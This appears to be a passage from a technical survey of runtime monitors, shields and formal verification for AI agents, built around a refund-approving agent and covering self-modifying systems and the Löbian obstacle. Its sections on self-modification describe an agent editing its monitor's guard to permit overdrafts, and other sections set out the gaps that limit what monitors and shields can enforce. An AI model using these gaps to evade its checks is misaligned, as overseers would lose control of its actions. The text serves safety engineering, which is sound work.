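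| The agent requests | The monitor lets through | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| approve(30) | nothing | approve(30) |
| message to the customer | approve(30), then the message | nothing |

The monitor postpones the approval until the agent writes the message, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will write it. If the agent never does, the refund never enters the queue, and the run complies with the rule because it contains no approval. If the agent does write the message, both actions take effect in the order the agent chose.

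Holding actions back causes problems that the table does not show. If the bank settles while the monitor is holding the approval, the customer has to wait for the next settlement. The agent may also need a reply to approve(30) before it can write the message. The monitor must then either leave the agent waiting or report a success that hasn't happened yet. A false report gives the agent wrong information about the queue, and it may base later decisions on that information. Holding back doesn't help when the agent needs the real result of an action to continue, such as the contents of a file.

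The monitor could instead insert a standard message whenever the agent approves a refund. It would then need access to the shop's messaging system and a correct text for each case, which adds to the trusted base. Altering an action can also satisfy a rule while serving the customer badly. If the limit is 50 dollars per approval, a monitor could change approve(70) to approve(50). But if the agent has already promised the customer 70 dollars, it would be better to refuse the request and explain why.

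### Events the monitor can see but not prevent

The theory so far assumes that the monitor can stop whatever comes next, but Schneider noted that it cannot stop time. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the resource" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because halting the program does not halt the clock. The monitor can enforce a version of the rule that counts the program's own steps instead of seconds.

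Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and worked out which rules remain enforceable. Roughly, the monitor must be able to compute whether a run complies, the rule must be a safety property, and no event outside the monitor's control may turn a compliant run into a violation.

In the refund system, the monitor can control approvals but can only observe settlements, the chargeback and the passage of time. The 100-dollar limit on the queue passes the test because settlement empties the queue and the chargeback does not change it. The limits on the size and number of approvals also pass, because only the agent can break them.

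The shop's actual requirement, b ≥ 0, fails because of the chargeback. A shield can still guarantee it by enforcing a stricter rule, but the shield then also refuses refunds that would have done no harm because no chargeback came. How much this restricts the agent depends on how many states the stricter rule excludes. Finding the least restrictive rule requires a separate step, computing the safe set.

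Sometimes the stricter rule is useless. Under the bank's three-day deadline, approving even one dollar creates a payment that the bank might make late, so the monitor can guarantee the deadline only by blocking every approval. In practice, it would record late payments and alert someone.

A small change in wording can make a rule about time enforceable. The passing of time alone cannot break the rule "The agent approves no refund more than three days after the customer's request." The agent would have to approve a refund late, and the monitor can block that approval.

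### Rules that compare possible runs

The rule about customers' answers raises a different problem, because each run can look proper on its own and the leak appears only when someone compares two runs. Suppose the shop may start the day in state (100, 0, 1), with a payment that a customer can still dispute, or in state (100, 0, 0), with no such payment. A monitor that protects the balance refuses a 70-dollar refund in the first case and allows it in the second. A customer who knows the balance and asks for 70 dollars can then infer from the answer whether someone else's payment is open to dispute.

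Security researchers call the requirement that rules out such leaks *noninterference*. Its simplest form covers programs that make no random choices, and requires two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs are. An agent built on a language model often makes random choices, so its answers can differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the secret. The definition then has to compare how likely each answer is under different secret inputs.

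Schneider explained why no monitor can enforce this kind of rule by watching a single run. If every conceivable run is possible, nothing leaks, because every secret occurs together with every public output. Removing some of those runs can create a correlation between secrets and outputs, which is a leak. A monitor works by removing runs. This never breaks a safety property, but in the refund example the monitor itself causes the leak by removing the run in which the customer receives 70 dollars while a dispute is possible.

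Clarkson and Schneider later called requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. A property is a set of runs and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so deciding whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty requires knowing all the runs the system can produce.

Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter safety property that rules them out, such as "no upload after reading a secret". This property keeps the secret out of later uploads, but it also blocks harmless ones. For example, an agent that reads a password to log in can't upload a public price list afterwards. The shop could likewise treat a dispute as always possible and refuse the 70 dollars in both cases. The answer then reveals nothing about other customers, but on days without an open dispute the shop holds back 40 dollars that it could safely have refunded.

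### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The answers below assume that the monitor detects and correctly identifies every relevant event. "Approximately" means that the monitor can guarantee the rule only by also blocking some runs that would have complied.

| Type of rule | Example | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Single state that only the agent's actions can violate | The queue never holds more than 100 dollars | Exactly |
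| Single state that outside events can also violate | The balance never falls below 0 | Approximately, by refusing some approvals early |
| Transition caused by the agent | No approval exceeds 50 dollars | Exactly |
| History that forbids a later action by the agent | No upload after reading a secret | Exactly |
| Duty that an action creates for the agent | A message to the customer follows every approval | Approximately by refusal; exactly by editing, if the monitor can hold the action back without harm |
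| Deadline for someone else | The bank pays each refund within three days | Not at all, unless the monitor refuses every approval |
| Liveness that depends on someone else | The bank eventually pays each refund | Not at all, unless the monitor refuses every approval |
| Comparison of possible runs | One customer's answer reveals nothing about another's dispute | Approximately, through a stricter safety property |

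## Proving that every permitted step keeps the invariant

The shop can still lose its money even if a monitor perfectly enforces the limits on the queue and on single approvals. To find a guard that protects the account, engineers try to prove that the requirement always holds and look at where the proof fails. They use induction, as Floyd did for programs. They check that a statement is true in every initial state and that each kind of transition keeps it true. If both checks succeed, the statement stays true in runs of any length.

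### The refund account without the chargeback

The example is simpler when no customer can dispute a payment. The system then starts with b = 100, q = 0 and c = 0. A chargeback requires c = 1, and no transition sets c to 1, so only approvals and settlements can occur. The shop still requires b ≥ 0, and the only guard on approve(x) is still x > 0.

The statement b ≥ 0 is true at the start. An approval doesn't change b, so the statement stays true. The proof fails at settlement, which replaces b with b − q. If b = 100 and q = 150, settlement leaves b = −50.

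A failure like this means that the rules are wrong if the system can reach the state in question. Otherwise, the statement may only be too weak to prove. Here the system can reach that state, because approve(150) leads there directly from the start, so the shop has to change its rules.

The earlier limit q ≤ 100 excludes the state with q = 150, but it is not enough to keep the balance from going negative. The state with b = 30 and q = 100 satisfies both the limit and b ≥ 0, and settlement then gives −70. This state is also reachable if the agent approves 70 dollars, the bank settles, and the agent approves another 100. The limit fails because it compares the queue with a fixed number instead of with the balance.

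The statement b − q ≥ 0 makes that comparison. It means that the account can cover everything the agent has approved, and it implies b ≥ 0 because q is never negative. After approve(x), the difference is b − (q + x), which is at least 0 exactly when q + x ≤ b, so this condition is the guard. With it, every case of the proof succeeds.

| Case | New values | b′ − q′ | Why it is at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
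| start | b = 100, q = 0 | 100 | directly |
| approve(x), allowed if x > 0 and q + x ≤ b | b′ = b, q′ = q + x | b − (q + x) | the guard |
| settle | b′ = b − q, q′ = 0 | b − q | it was at least 0 before |

With 70 dollars in the queue, the monitor now refuses approve(40), because 70 + 40 exceeds the balance of 100, but allows approve(30). Settlement then brings the balance to 0, and the monitor refuses every later approval. The guard is no stricter than necessary, because if it allowed an approval with q + x > b, an immediate settlement would overdraw the account. But the guard is too weak once a chargeback is possible, since it allows the 70-dollar approval that led to the overdraft in the first run.

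### Why a stronger statement is easier to prove

With the new guard, b ≥ 0 is an invariant but still not an inductive invariant. A proof by induction has to cover every state in which b ≥ 0, including b = 100 with q = 150, even though no run can reach that state any more. The statement b − q ≥ 0 excludes it.

Replacing a statement with one that implies it is called *strengthening*. A stronger statement can be easier to prove because the statement appears twice in each case, once as an assumption about the state before the step and once as the conclusion about the state after it. Strengthening therefore gives the prover more to assume. But the stronger statement must also hold after every transition, so strengthening it to fix one case can break another.

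An inductive proof also shows how much has to be proved again when a feature is added. Suppose the shop lets the agent cancel part of the queue, with an action cancel(x) that lowers q by x and requires 0 < x ≤ q. The proof needs one more case, in which b − q rises by x and so stays at least 0, and the old cases remain valid. If the feature needed a new variable or a stronger invariant, the engineers would have to recheck all the old cases.

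### Checking every state instead

A *model checker* can test a requirement without an inductive invariant. It starts from the initial states, follows every transition, and tests the requirement in each new state until it finds no more. If the requirement fails in some state, the checker prints the run that led there. That run is as short as possible if the checker explores shorter runs before longer ones. In the refund system with the old guard, that run would have two steps, an approval of more than 100 dollars followed by a settlement.

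The checker needs a finite model, so the engineers would have to put an upper limit on x before they could find that run. With the new guard, x can't exceed b, so the limit is unnecessary. The reachable states are then all 5,151 states with 0 ≤ q ≤ b ≤ 100. A computer can check them in a moment, but the number grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed.

| Refund system with the new guard | Reachable states |
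|---|---|
| One account of 100 dollars, counted in dollars | 5,151 |
| One account of 100 dollars, counted in cents | 50,015,001 |
| Three separate accounts of 100 dollars, counted in dollars | about 137 billion |

Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. Tools can delay it, for example by treating interchangeable accounts as one or by describing many states with a single formula. The deductive proof avoids it here because the three cases in the table above hold for any non-negative starting balance and any unit of money. Covering three accounts only requires repeating the same argument for each one.

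Deduction is difficult because someone has to find the inductive invariant, and no algorithm can do that for every program. The refund system needs only one inequality, but a system with dozens of variables and kinds of transition may need a long list of facts that support one another. A failed proof is also harder to interpret than a model checker's counterexample, which shows a real fault in the model. The failed proof may point to a state that the system can reach, which calls for a new guard, or to one that it can't reach, which calls for a stronger invariant. The theorem prover may also have failed to prove a case that is true. It is therefore sensible to run a model checker on a small version of the system first, and attempt the general proof once the checker finds no more counterexamples.

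### A model with 273 states

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies model checking to Antahkarana, software for running agents that learn and revise their own policies. A new capability can enter the software only after it passes automatic tests that Soni wrote before the capability. Each release must also preserve the invariants of earlier releases.

The most important invariant is that no action takes effect without an unexpired token that the monitor has issued for that particular action. The second is that each token can be used only once, and the third is that an agent does nothing after a supervisor has paused or stopped it. Soni's checker confirmed all three over the 291 reachable states of a small model.

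A later release added an agent that plans, calls tools and learns. Its model records the agent's actions, budget and obligations and has 273 reachable states. Five invariants hold in all of them:

- the agent cannot call a tool without a token;
- it stays within its budget;
- it never grants itself permission to write;
- when it forgets a record, it also forgets whatever it derived from that record;
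- it does not drop an obligation when obligations conflict.

A checker with a bug that hides every failure would also report success, so Soni runs the checker on deliberately broken models too, each of which permits a step that an invariant forbids. In broken versions of the original model, the checker found an action without a token in 4 steps, a reused token in 5 and an action after a pause in 8. It also rejected all five broken versions of the agent model. These trials are part of the permanent test suite, so the tests would fail if a change disabled the checker.

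The broken models show that the checker can detect the mistakes Soni thought of. They cannot show that the invariants cover everything they should, and neither can the errors that Moon and Varshney planted.

Checking all 273 states of the agent model establishes whether the invariant holds for that model. This helps find faults in how components work together, which may need only a few steps but an unusual order of events. The result does not extend to larger budgets or more tools unless someone shows that these introduce no new faults. For example, a refund model that starts with 3 dollars has 10 reachable states under the new guard. Checking it with the old guard and a small limit on x would reveal the overdraft. But neither version could reveal a mistaken exception for refunds above 50 dollars, because neither allows a refund that large.

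The model also leaves out the learned function that scores each action's risk, although the monitor relies on that score. If the function gives a harmful action a low score, the monitor issues a valid token and every invariant about tokens still holds. Soni acknowledges both limits and plans to replace enumeration with inductive invariants, which would remove the size limit but not the dependence on the score.

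Soni also reports that six core invariants held through six further releases, one of which added three capabilities without requiring a new invariant. A new capability plausibly needs no new invariant if it sends its actions through the same monitor, because it adds no new way for an action to take effect. But the exhaustive check, as described, covers only three of the six invariants. All the results come from Soni's tests of Soni's own software, a weakness acknowledged in the paper.

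### A deductive proof about an agent's progress

A deductive argument for an agent can be very short when the assumptions do most of the work. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes an agent that works unattended through a plan and ends in one of two states, DONE for success or STALL for an honest stop. A false success is a run that ends in DONE although the agent has not reached the goal. To rule it out, the paper assumes that:

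- an automatic check on a step of the plan never passes unless that step's condition is true;
- the program can reach DONE only if the required checks have actually run and passed;
- the conditions along any path to DONE together imply the goal.

If a run ends in DONE, the checks on its path have passed. Their conditions were therefore true, and the agent has reached the goal. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. It also holds if a check wrongly fails, since that leads at worst to an unnecessary stop.

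The argument holds for plans of any length, which enumerating a small model could not show. But much of the difficulty is in meeting its assumptions. Someone has to write checks that never pass wrongly and a plan whose conditions imply the goal. The conditions must also all be true at the end, although the agent checks them at different times. If a coding agent passes its tests and then edits the code again, the tests may no longer pass when the run finishes. So either the later steps must preserve the earlier conditions, as settlement must preserve b − q ≥ 0, or a final check must test them again.

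### When a step changes the rules

In all these proofs, the set of permitted transitions stays fixed. An agent that can rewrite its own program, build a successor or edit the monitor's rules might change that set while it runs.

The refund proof still holds if the agent is replaced by one that acts through the same boundary, because it covers every approval that satisfies q + x ≤ b, whoever proposes it. But if the rules can change, the guard becomes part of the state, and editing it becomes a transition. Suppose the agent changes the guard to q + x ≤ b + 50. The edit moves no money, so b − q ≥ 0 is still true right after it. The agent can then approve 150 dollars, and the next settlement overdraws the account.

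To cover such edits, the invariant must also include the condition that every approval the current guard allows keeps b − q at least 0. The system may then accept an edit only if this condition remains true. Each proposed edit therefore needs a proof, and it matters who produces and checks that proof.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gave both jobs to the program that rewrites itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary method for solving its tasks and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

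The search produces pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof about it. The machine keeps searching until it proves a theorem of this form:

u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t)

Here u is the utility function, and t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. The machine runs the replacement only after both are done, and the replacement may overwrite nearly everything, including the proof search. Until the switch, the machine can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. These add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the machine's memory, so no program can insert a false step.

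An agent that keeps its present program continues to search for replacements, so the utility of keeping the program already takes account of any better one the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. The proof also takes account of later rewrites, because a replacement's utility depends on everything it goes on to do, including how it changes itself.

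The theorem is relative to the utility function and the axioms, and it assumes the axioms are consistent. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a bad rewrite. The machine must also ignore improvements it cannot prove, or cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber shows that some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any rewrite useful.

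The theorem compares expected utility and does not require that b ≥ 0, so a rewrite that sometimes overdraws the shop's account could pass if it brought enough reward elsewhere. To protect the balance, the designers would have to require a proof that the rewrite preserves the invariant as well as a proof that it is useful.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine of this kind faces a logical problem when it relies on proofs that its replacement will produce. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this problem the Löbian obstacle. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like repeated tiles on a floor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains the obstacle in terms of what a machine has permission to do.

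Let S be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(A) be the statement that S proves A. An agent M₁ takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. M₁ considers handing control to M₂, which follows the same rule and uses the same system. The obvious argument for doing so has three steps:

1. If M₂ takes an action, M₂ has proved in S that the action is safe.
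2. So S proves that the action is safe.
3. So the action is safe.

Step 3 requires Prov(A) → A, meaning that if S proves A, then A is true. People who trust S readily accept this, but S cannot prove it in general. By Löb's theorem, S proves Prov(A) → A only if it also proves A. So M₁ can use step 3 only for actions that it could prove safe without M₂'s help.

The case where A is the false statement 0 = 1 shows why. Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then means that S never proves 0 = 1, and so that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

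Before handing over control, M₁ would therefore have to prove that everything M₂ might do is safe, which removes much of the reason for building a more capable successor. Some handovers are still possible, however. If M₂'s code contains the guard q + x ≤ b, M₁ can prove from the code that all M₂'s approvals keep b − q at least 0. This is the same proof as before, and it doesn't assume that whatever S proves is true. The difficulty arises when the only reason to trust M₂ is that it will prove its actions safe, using reasoning that M₁ has not yet examined.

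### Proposed ways round it

An agent can prove that a weaker system than its own is sound, so M₁ could accept an M₂ that reasons in such a system, and M₂ could accept an M₃ that reasons in an even weaker one. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and a chain that starts at a fixed strength eventually ends.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this decline by constructing infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. They regarded this as only a partial answer to the underlying puzzles, and Weaver considers the constructions clever but nonstandard.

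Weaver's own solution weakens what an agent has to prove. It adds a symbol □, where □A says that A is assertible, meaning that a perfect rational justification for A exists. In this system A implies □A, but no axiom lets it infer A from □A. The system can then prove that each of its theorems is assertible without proving that they are all true. Weaver adds the rule that if A gives an agent permission to act, □A does too, so the agent can act on a report that an assistant has proved A.

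Handing over control is harder, because M₁ must approve all M₂'s future judgements in advance. Weaver lets M₁ act when it can prove the statement formed by applying □ ("it is assertible that") κ₁ times to its goal. M₂ needs κ₂ applications, M₃ needs κ₃ and so on, each κ being one less than the last. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever without becoming negative, so the κ's have no definite values. Weaver admits that this solution is also nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed.

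If the rules for trusting a successor are too generous, an agent can postpone an important task because it expects its next version to do it. The next version reasons the same way, and the task never gets done. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the procrastination paradox. In its model, simple approaches led either to this paradox or to an agent that could not justify even obviously safe rewrites. The paradox violates liveness, the requirement that the task eventually gets done, even though each postponement can be safe on its own.

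Other proposals change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Its agents have consistent beliefs backed by strong evidence, and they don't always know whether they know something. This may describe an agent with incomplete information well, but M₁ originally required proof that its successor was safe, and strong evidence is weaker than proof.

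Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. They assume a fair world, in which utility depends only on an agent's outward behavior, not on how it decides. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same utility as one that produces the same behavior without it, so an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

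Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. They also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, but that proof also assumes, roughly, that the agent's separate choices already fit together well. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. Both results concern what the agent prefers. An agent indifferent between two plans could still choose the one that modifies it, and a stable preference doesn't establish that b ≥ 0.

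### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Weaver also mentions a much simpler solution, in which the successor M₂ only searches for proofs and M₁ keeps control of every action. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. A fixed checker can check each proof line by line without assuming that M₂ reasons correctly. Checking a refund takes one addition and one comparison, but Weaver notes that checking a proof may be tedious, or impossible if the proof is astronomically long.

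Soni's software follows this plan. Its improvement program can propose changes, such as a new threshold or blocked category, only in a small language for policy rules. That language cannot express changes to the tests, the verifier or the other parts that judge a proposal. A separate mechanism determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, without relying on the proposer's description. Stricter changes can take effect automatically after testing, but a person must accept every looser one. In one demonstration, the software changed the risk score at which it notifies someone, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.59.

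Stricter rules are safe to accept automatically when the invariant has been proved by induction. If every permitted transition preserves b − q ≥ 0, removing some transitions leaves only ones that still preserve it. A new limit of 50 dollars per approval therefore needs no new proof. Changing the guard to q + x ≤ b + 50 permits additional approvals, and the proof fails for them.

Soni uses a different test for changes to an agent's abilities, because these changes can't be ranked from strict to loose. The software adopts a change only if the change strictly improves results on externally verified answers and passes an attack test. A check of all 72 possible inputs to a model of this test confirmed, among other things, that the improvement program cannot edit the criteria. In a single trial on real hardware, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70% on questions held back for testing. The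 test rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. The trial shows that the test can work, but checking 72 inputs cannot establish that higher scores on a set of questions mean a safer agent.

A fixed checker does not overcome Löb's theorem. The engineers assume the checker is sound, so it becomes part of the trusted base. They can examine it before the agent runs, which they cannot do with proofs that a successor has yet to write. The arrangement fails if the agent can reach the checker by another route. Soni also concedes that verifying the limits on proposals does not verify the whole improvement program.

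Only tightening is automatic, so if people rarely review proposals to loosen the policy, it can become steadily stricter until the agent does little useful work.

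## Refusing steps that make a later violation unavoidable

Once a customer can dispute a payment again, the guard q + x ≤ b is too weak, because it still allows approve(70). The requirement holds right after that approval and after the next bank move, which leaves a balance of 30 dollars if it is a settlement or 60 if it is a chargeback. The account is overdrawn only after the second bank move.

In some systems, a violation may become unavoidable fifty moves before it happens, so looking ahead a fixed number of steps doesn't work in general. The monitor needs the *safe set*, the states from which it can still prevent every violation, whatever else happens. A shield is a monitor that allows an action only if the resulting state is in that set.

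### A game against the environment

Computer scientists find the safe set by treating the problem as a game between the monitor and its environment. The monitor decides which of the agent's requests take effect, and the environment, in this case the bank, decides when to settle and whether to charge back. The environment wins if the balance ever falls below 0; otherwise the monitor wins. The model doesn't specify what the bank will do, so a guarantee has to cover the least favorable order of events, even though the bank has no interest in overdrawing the account.

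The algorithm works by elimination:

1. Start with all the states that meet the requirement.
2. Remove every state from which a single uncontrolled event leads out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a round removes nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set. No uncontrolled event leads out of this set, and the monitor refuses every approval that would, so a run that starts in the set stays there. From a removed state, the environment can force a violation through a series of uncontrolled events, so any monitor that guarantees the requirement must refuse steps into these states. The shield refuses only those steps, which makes it as permissive as the guarantee allows. If the initial state is outside the safe set, no monitor can guarantee the requirement.

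This version assumes that refusing a request leaves everything as it was. That is true of the refund agent but not of a moving car, which keeps moving even if the monitor refuses every command. For a car, step 2 must also remove any state in which no available command, including braking, keeps the car inside the set.

### The refund agent with the chargeback restored

The requirement is b ≥ 0, so the algorithm starts with all states in which the balance is not negative. The expression 40c equals 40 while the chargeback may still come and 0 afterwards.

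**Round 1.** Settlement changes the balance to b − q, so a state can stay only if b − q ≥ 0. A chargeback changes the balance to b − 40, so a state with c = 1 can stay only if b ≥ 40. The remaining states satisfy b − q ≥ 0 and b ≥ 40c.

In round 2, each of the bank's moves must lead to a state that satisfies both of these conditions. Settlement leaves a balance of b − q, an empty queue and the same c, so the condition on the balance becomes b − q ≥ 40c. A chargeback leaves a balance of b − 40 and the same queue, so the condition b − q ≥ 0 becomes b − 40 − q ≥ 0, which is b − q ≥ 40c with c = 1. The remaining states satisfy b − q ≥ 40c.

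**Round 3.** Settlement leaves b − q and c unchanged. A chargeback lowers b − q by 40 and lowers 40c from 40 to 0. Both moves preserve the inequality, so this round removes nothing and the algorithm stops.

Four states show what each round does.

| State (b, q, c) | Removed in | How the bank can overdraw the account |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 150, 1) | round 1 | settle |
| (30, 0, 1) | round 1 | charge back |
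| (100, 70, 1) | round 2 | settle, then charge back |
| (100, 60, 1) | never | it cannot |

The new guard on approve(x) is x > 0 and q + x + 40c ≤ b. At the start, it allows an approval of at most 60 dollars, where the old guard allowed 100. If the agent approves 60 dollars, settlement and the chargeback together bring the balance to 0, in either order.

The inequality b − q ≥ 40c is also an inductive invariant. It is true at the start because 100 ≥ 40, the guard preserves it at each approval, and round 3 showed that the bank's moves preserve it too. The algorithm therefore produces the invariant along with the guard, so nobody has to find the invariant by studying failed proofs. With this guard, the system has 3,782 reachable states, few enough for a model checker to confirm that b ≥ 0 in all of them.

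The drawback is that 40 dollars stay locked up. In the model, only a chargeback can set c to 0, so if the customer never disputes the payment, the shop can never refund that money. The shop could add an event that occurs when the dispute period ends, sets c to 0 and leaves b and q unchanged. This event can't break the inequality, so the safe set stays the same, and the monitor can release the 40 dollars once the period ends.

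If a model has finitely many states, the algorithm always stops, because each round except the last removes at least one state. The refund model has infinitely many states, and the calculation ended quickly only because short inequalities describe the sets. For other infinite models, the algorithm may never stop.

### Shields for agents that learn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) brought this method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Without protection, such an agent discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. The paper took the idea of a shield from 2015 work by Bloem and others on correcting ordinary programs as they run. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the original shielding papers all build the shield the same way, from the strategy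 that allows every move that stays in the safe set.

To build a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety requirement as an automaton similar to Schneider's. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes roughly how the environment can behave. They combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent then chooses an action. A standard algorithm computes the game's safe set, which they call the winning region. The shield allows the actions that lead to a state in this region.

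One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never run dry or fill up. Each second, 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 liter flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the agent must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 liters. Three seconds can add 6 liters, which would bring 93 liters to 99 but 94 liters to the forbidden 100. The 93-liter limit comes from this calculation rather than from the requirement itself, like the 60-dollar limit for refunds.

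A shield can sit in one of two places:

- A *preemptive* shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from.
- A *post-posed* shield sits after the agent and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But an agent trained behind one may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

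Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. They report computing times for every shield except Seaquest's, and none took more than about 2 seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the agent's performance. On the water tank, agents found the best strategy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

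The shield's design affected what the agents learned. In the larger grid world, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties were equally safe but learned a worse route.

The main drawback, as Alshiekh and colleagues say, is that someone has to supply the abstraction. They consider this unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. The abstraction can be much simpler than the environment, but it must include everything the environment can do. If it also includes things the environment can't do, the shield is still safe but may refuse harmless actions. For example, if the shop's model allowed a chargeback of up to 100 dollars, the shield would refuse every refund while the dispute was open.

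An abstraction that leaves out possible behavior of the environment is dangerous. The shield only has to work in environments that match its model, so the construction counts a run as won once the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Suppose the agent approves 60 dollars, the bank settles, and the chargeback is 55 dollars because the bank adds a 15-dollar fee. The balance falls to −15 dollars even though the shield worked as proved. Engineers can test at run time whether the environment still matches the model, but the test may detect a mismatch only after the money has gone.

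### The same problem in control engineering

Ramadge and Wonham had developed a general theory of such problems in the 1980s, called *supervisory control*. A supervisor observes a system such as a production line. It can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. A specification is *controllable* if the events that the supervisor cannot disable never turn a permitted sequence of events into a forbidden one. More exactly, let L be the set of finite sequences that the system can produce, and K the set of permitted sequences, including all their beginnings. K is controllable if, for every s in K and every event u that the supervisor cannot disable, s followed by u is in K whenever it is in L.

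The shop's requirement b ≥ 0 is not controllable, because a chargeback can follow the permitted sequence "approve(70), settle". Ramadge and Wonham showed that every specification still has a largest controllable part, because the union of two controllable sets of sequences is also controllable. For the refund agent, this part consists of the sequences that keep b − q ≥ 40c, the same condition that the elimination rounds produced.

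Supervisory control usually also requires that the system can always still complete a task. This rules out supervisors that keep the system safe by stopping everything. The refund system with no end to the dispute period would fail this requirement if completing a task meant paying out the last 40 dollars without a chargeback.

For systems that change continuously, control engineers use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state x, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 exactly in the states the system may occupy. From each of these states, some available control must satisfy

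dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition forbids h to fall any further. Further inside, h may fall, but only slowly when the edge is close. A *safety filter* checks the agent's command against this condition and, if necessary, changes it as little as possible.

Suppose the agent could set the flow into the water tank to any value. Let h be 100 minus the level in liters, and let α(h) be 0.1h. At 90 liters the level may rise by at most 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1 liter per second, and at 99 liters by at most 0.1 liters per second. The level can approach 100 liters but never exceed it.

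The function h plays the same role as b − q − 40c in the refund system, and the choice of h has to account for later steps. For a car approaching a cliff, the distance d to the edge would be a poor choice, because brakes change the speed at once but the position only later. At full speed one meter from the edge, d is still positive, but the car can't stop in time. The function d − v²/(2a) subtracts the stopping distance, where v is the speed and a is the greatest braking deceleration. At 20 meters per second, with a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, it reaches 0 when the car is still 40 meters from the edge. Finding such a function for a complicated system is often as hard as finding an inductive invariant.

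### Accepting a small risk

The shields described so far refuse any step after which a violation could become unavoidable, however unlikely that violation is. A shop with 50 disputable payments of 40 dollars would have to hold 2,000 dollars in reserve, even if customers disputed only one payment in a thousand. Researchers have therefore built shields that limit the probability of a violation. These shields model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

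A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if the risk after it would exceed the lowest risk achievable from the current state by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design does not guarantee any limit on the overall risk. In one example, an agent twice chooses between a cautious action and one with an immediate 10% chance of a bad state. Whatever it chooses, it faces another 10% risk at the end. One risky choice gives a total risk of 19%, and two give 27.1%. Each risky choice on its own raises the risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that lets an action double the risk allows both, and the agent can exceed a 20% limit on the total risk.

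A better design cannot remove this difficulty completely. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already respects it. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always leads to a bad state. An agent that takes the bad action only in the left room respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. An agent that takes it in both rooms always reaches a bad state.

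When an agent in the left room proposes the bad action, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that respects the limit, but if it allows the action in both rooms, it lets through an agent that always does harm. As with noninterference, the requirement concerns all the runs an agent could produce, and the shield observes only one.

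Heck and colleagues analyze several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but it may let other agents exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the agent's other choices. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in their tests it was as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk. A third option is to divide the permitted risk in advance, for example by allowing the bad action only in the left room. This also keeps every agent within the limit, and making the shield any more permissive would break that guarantee.

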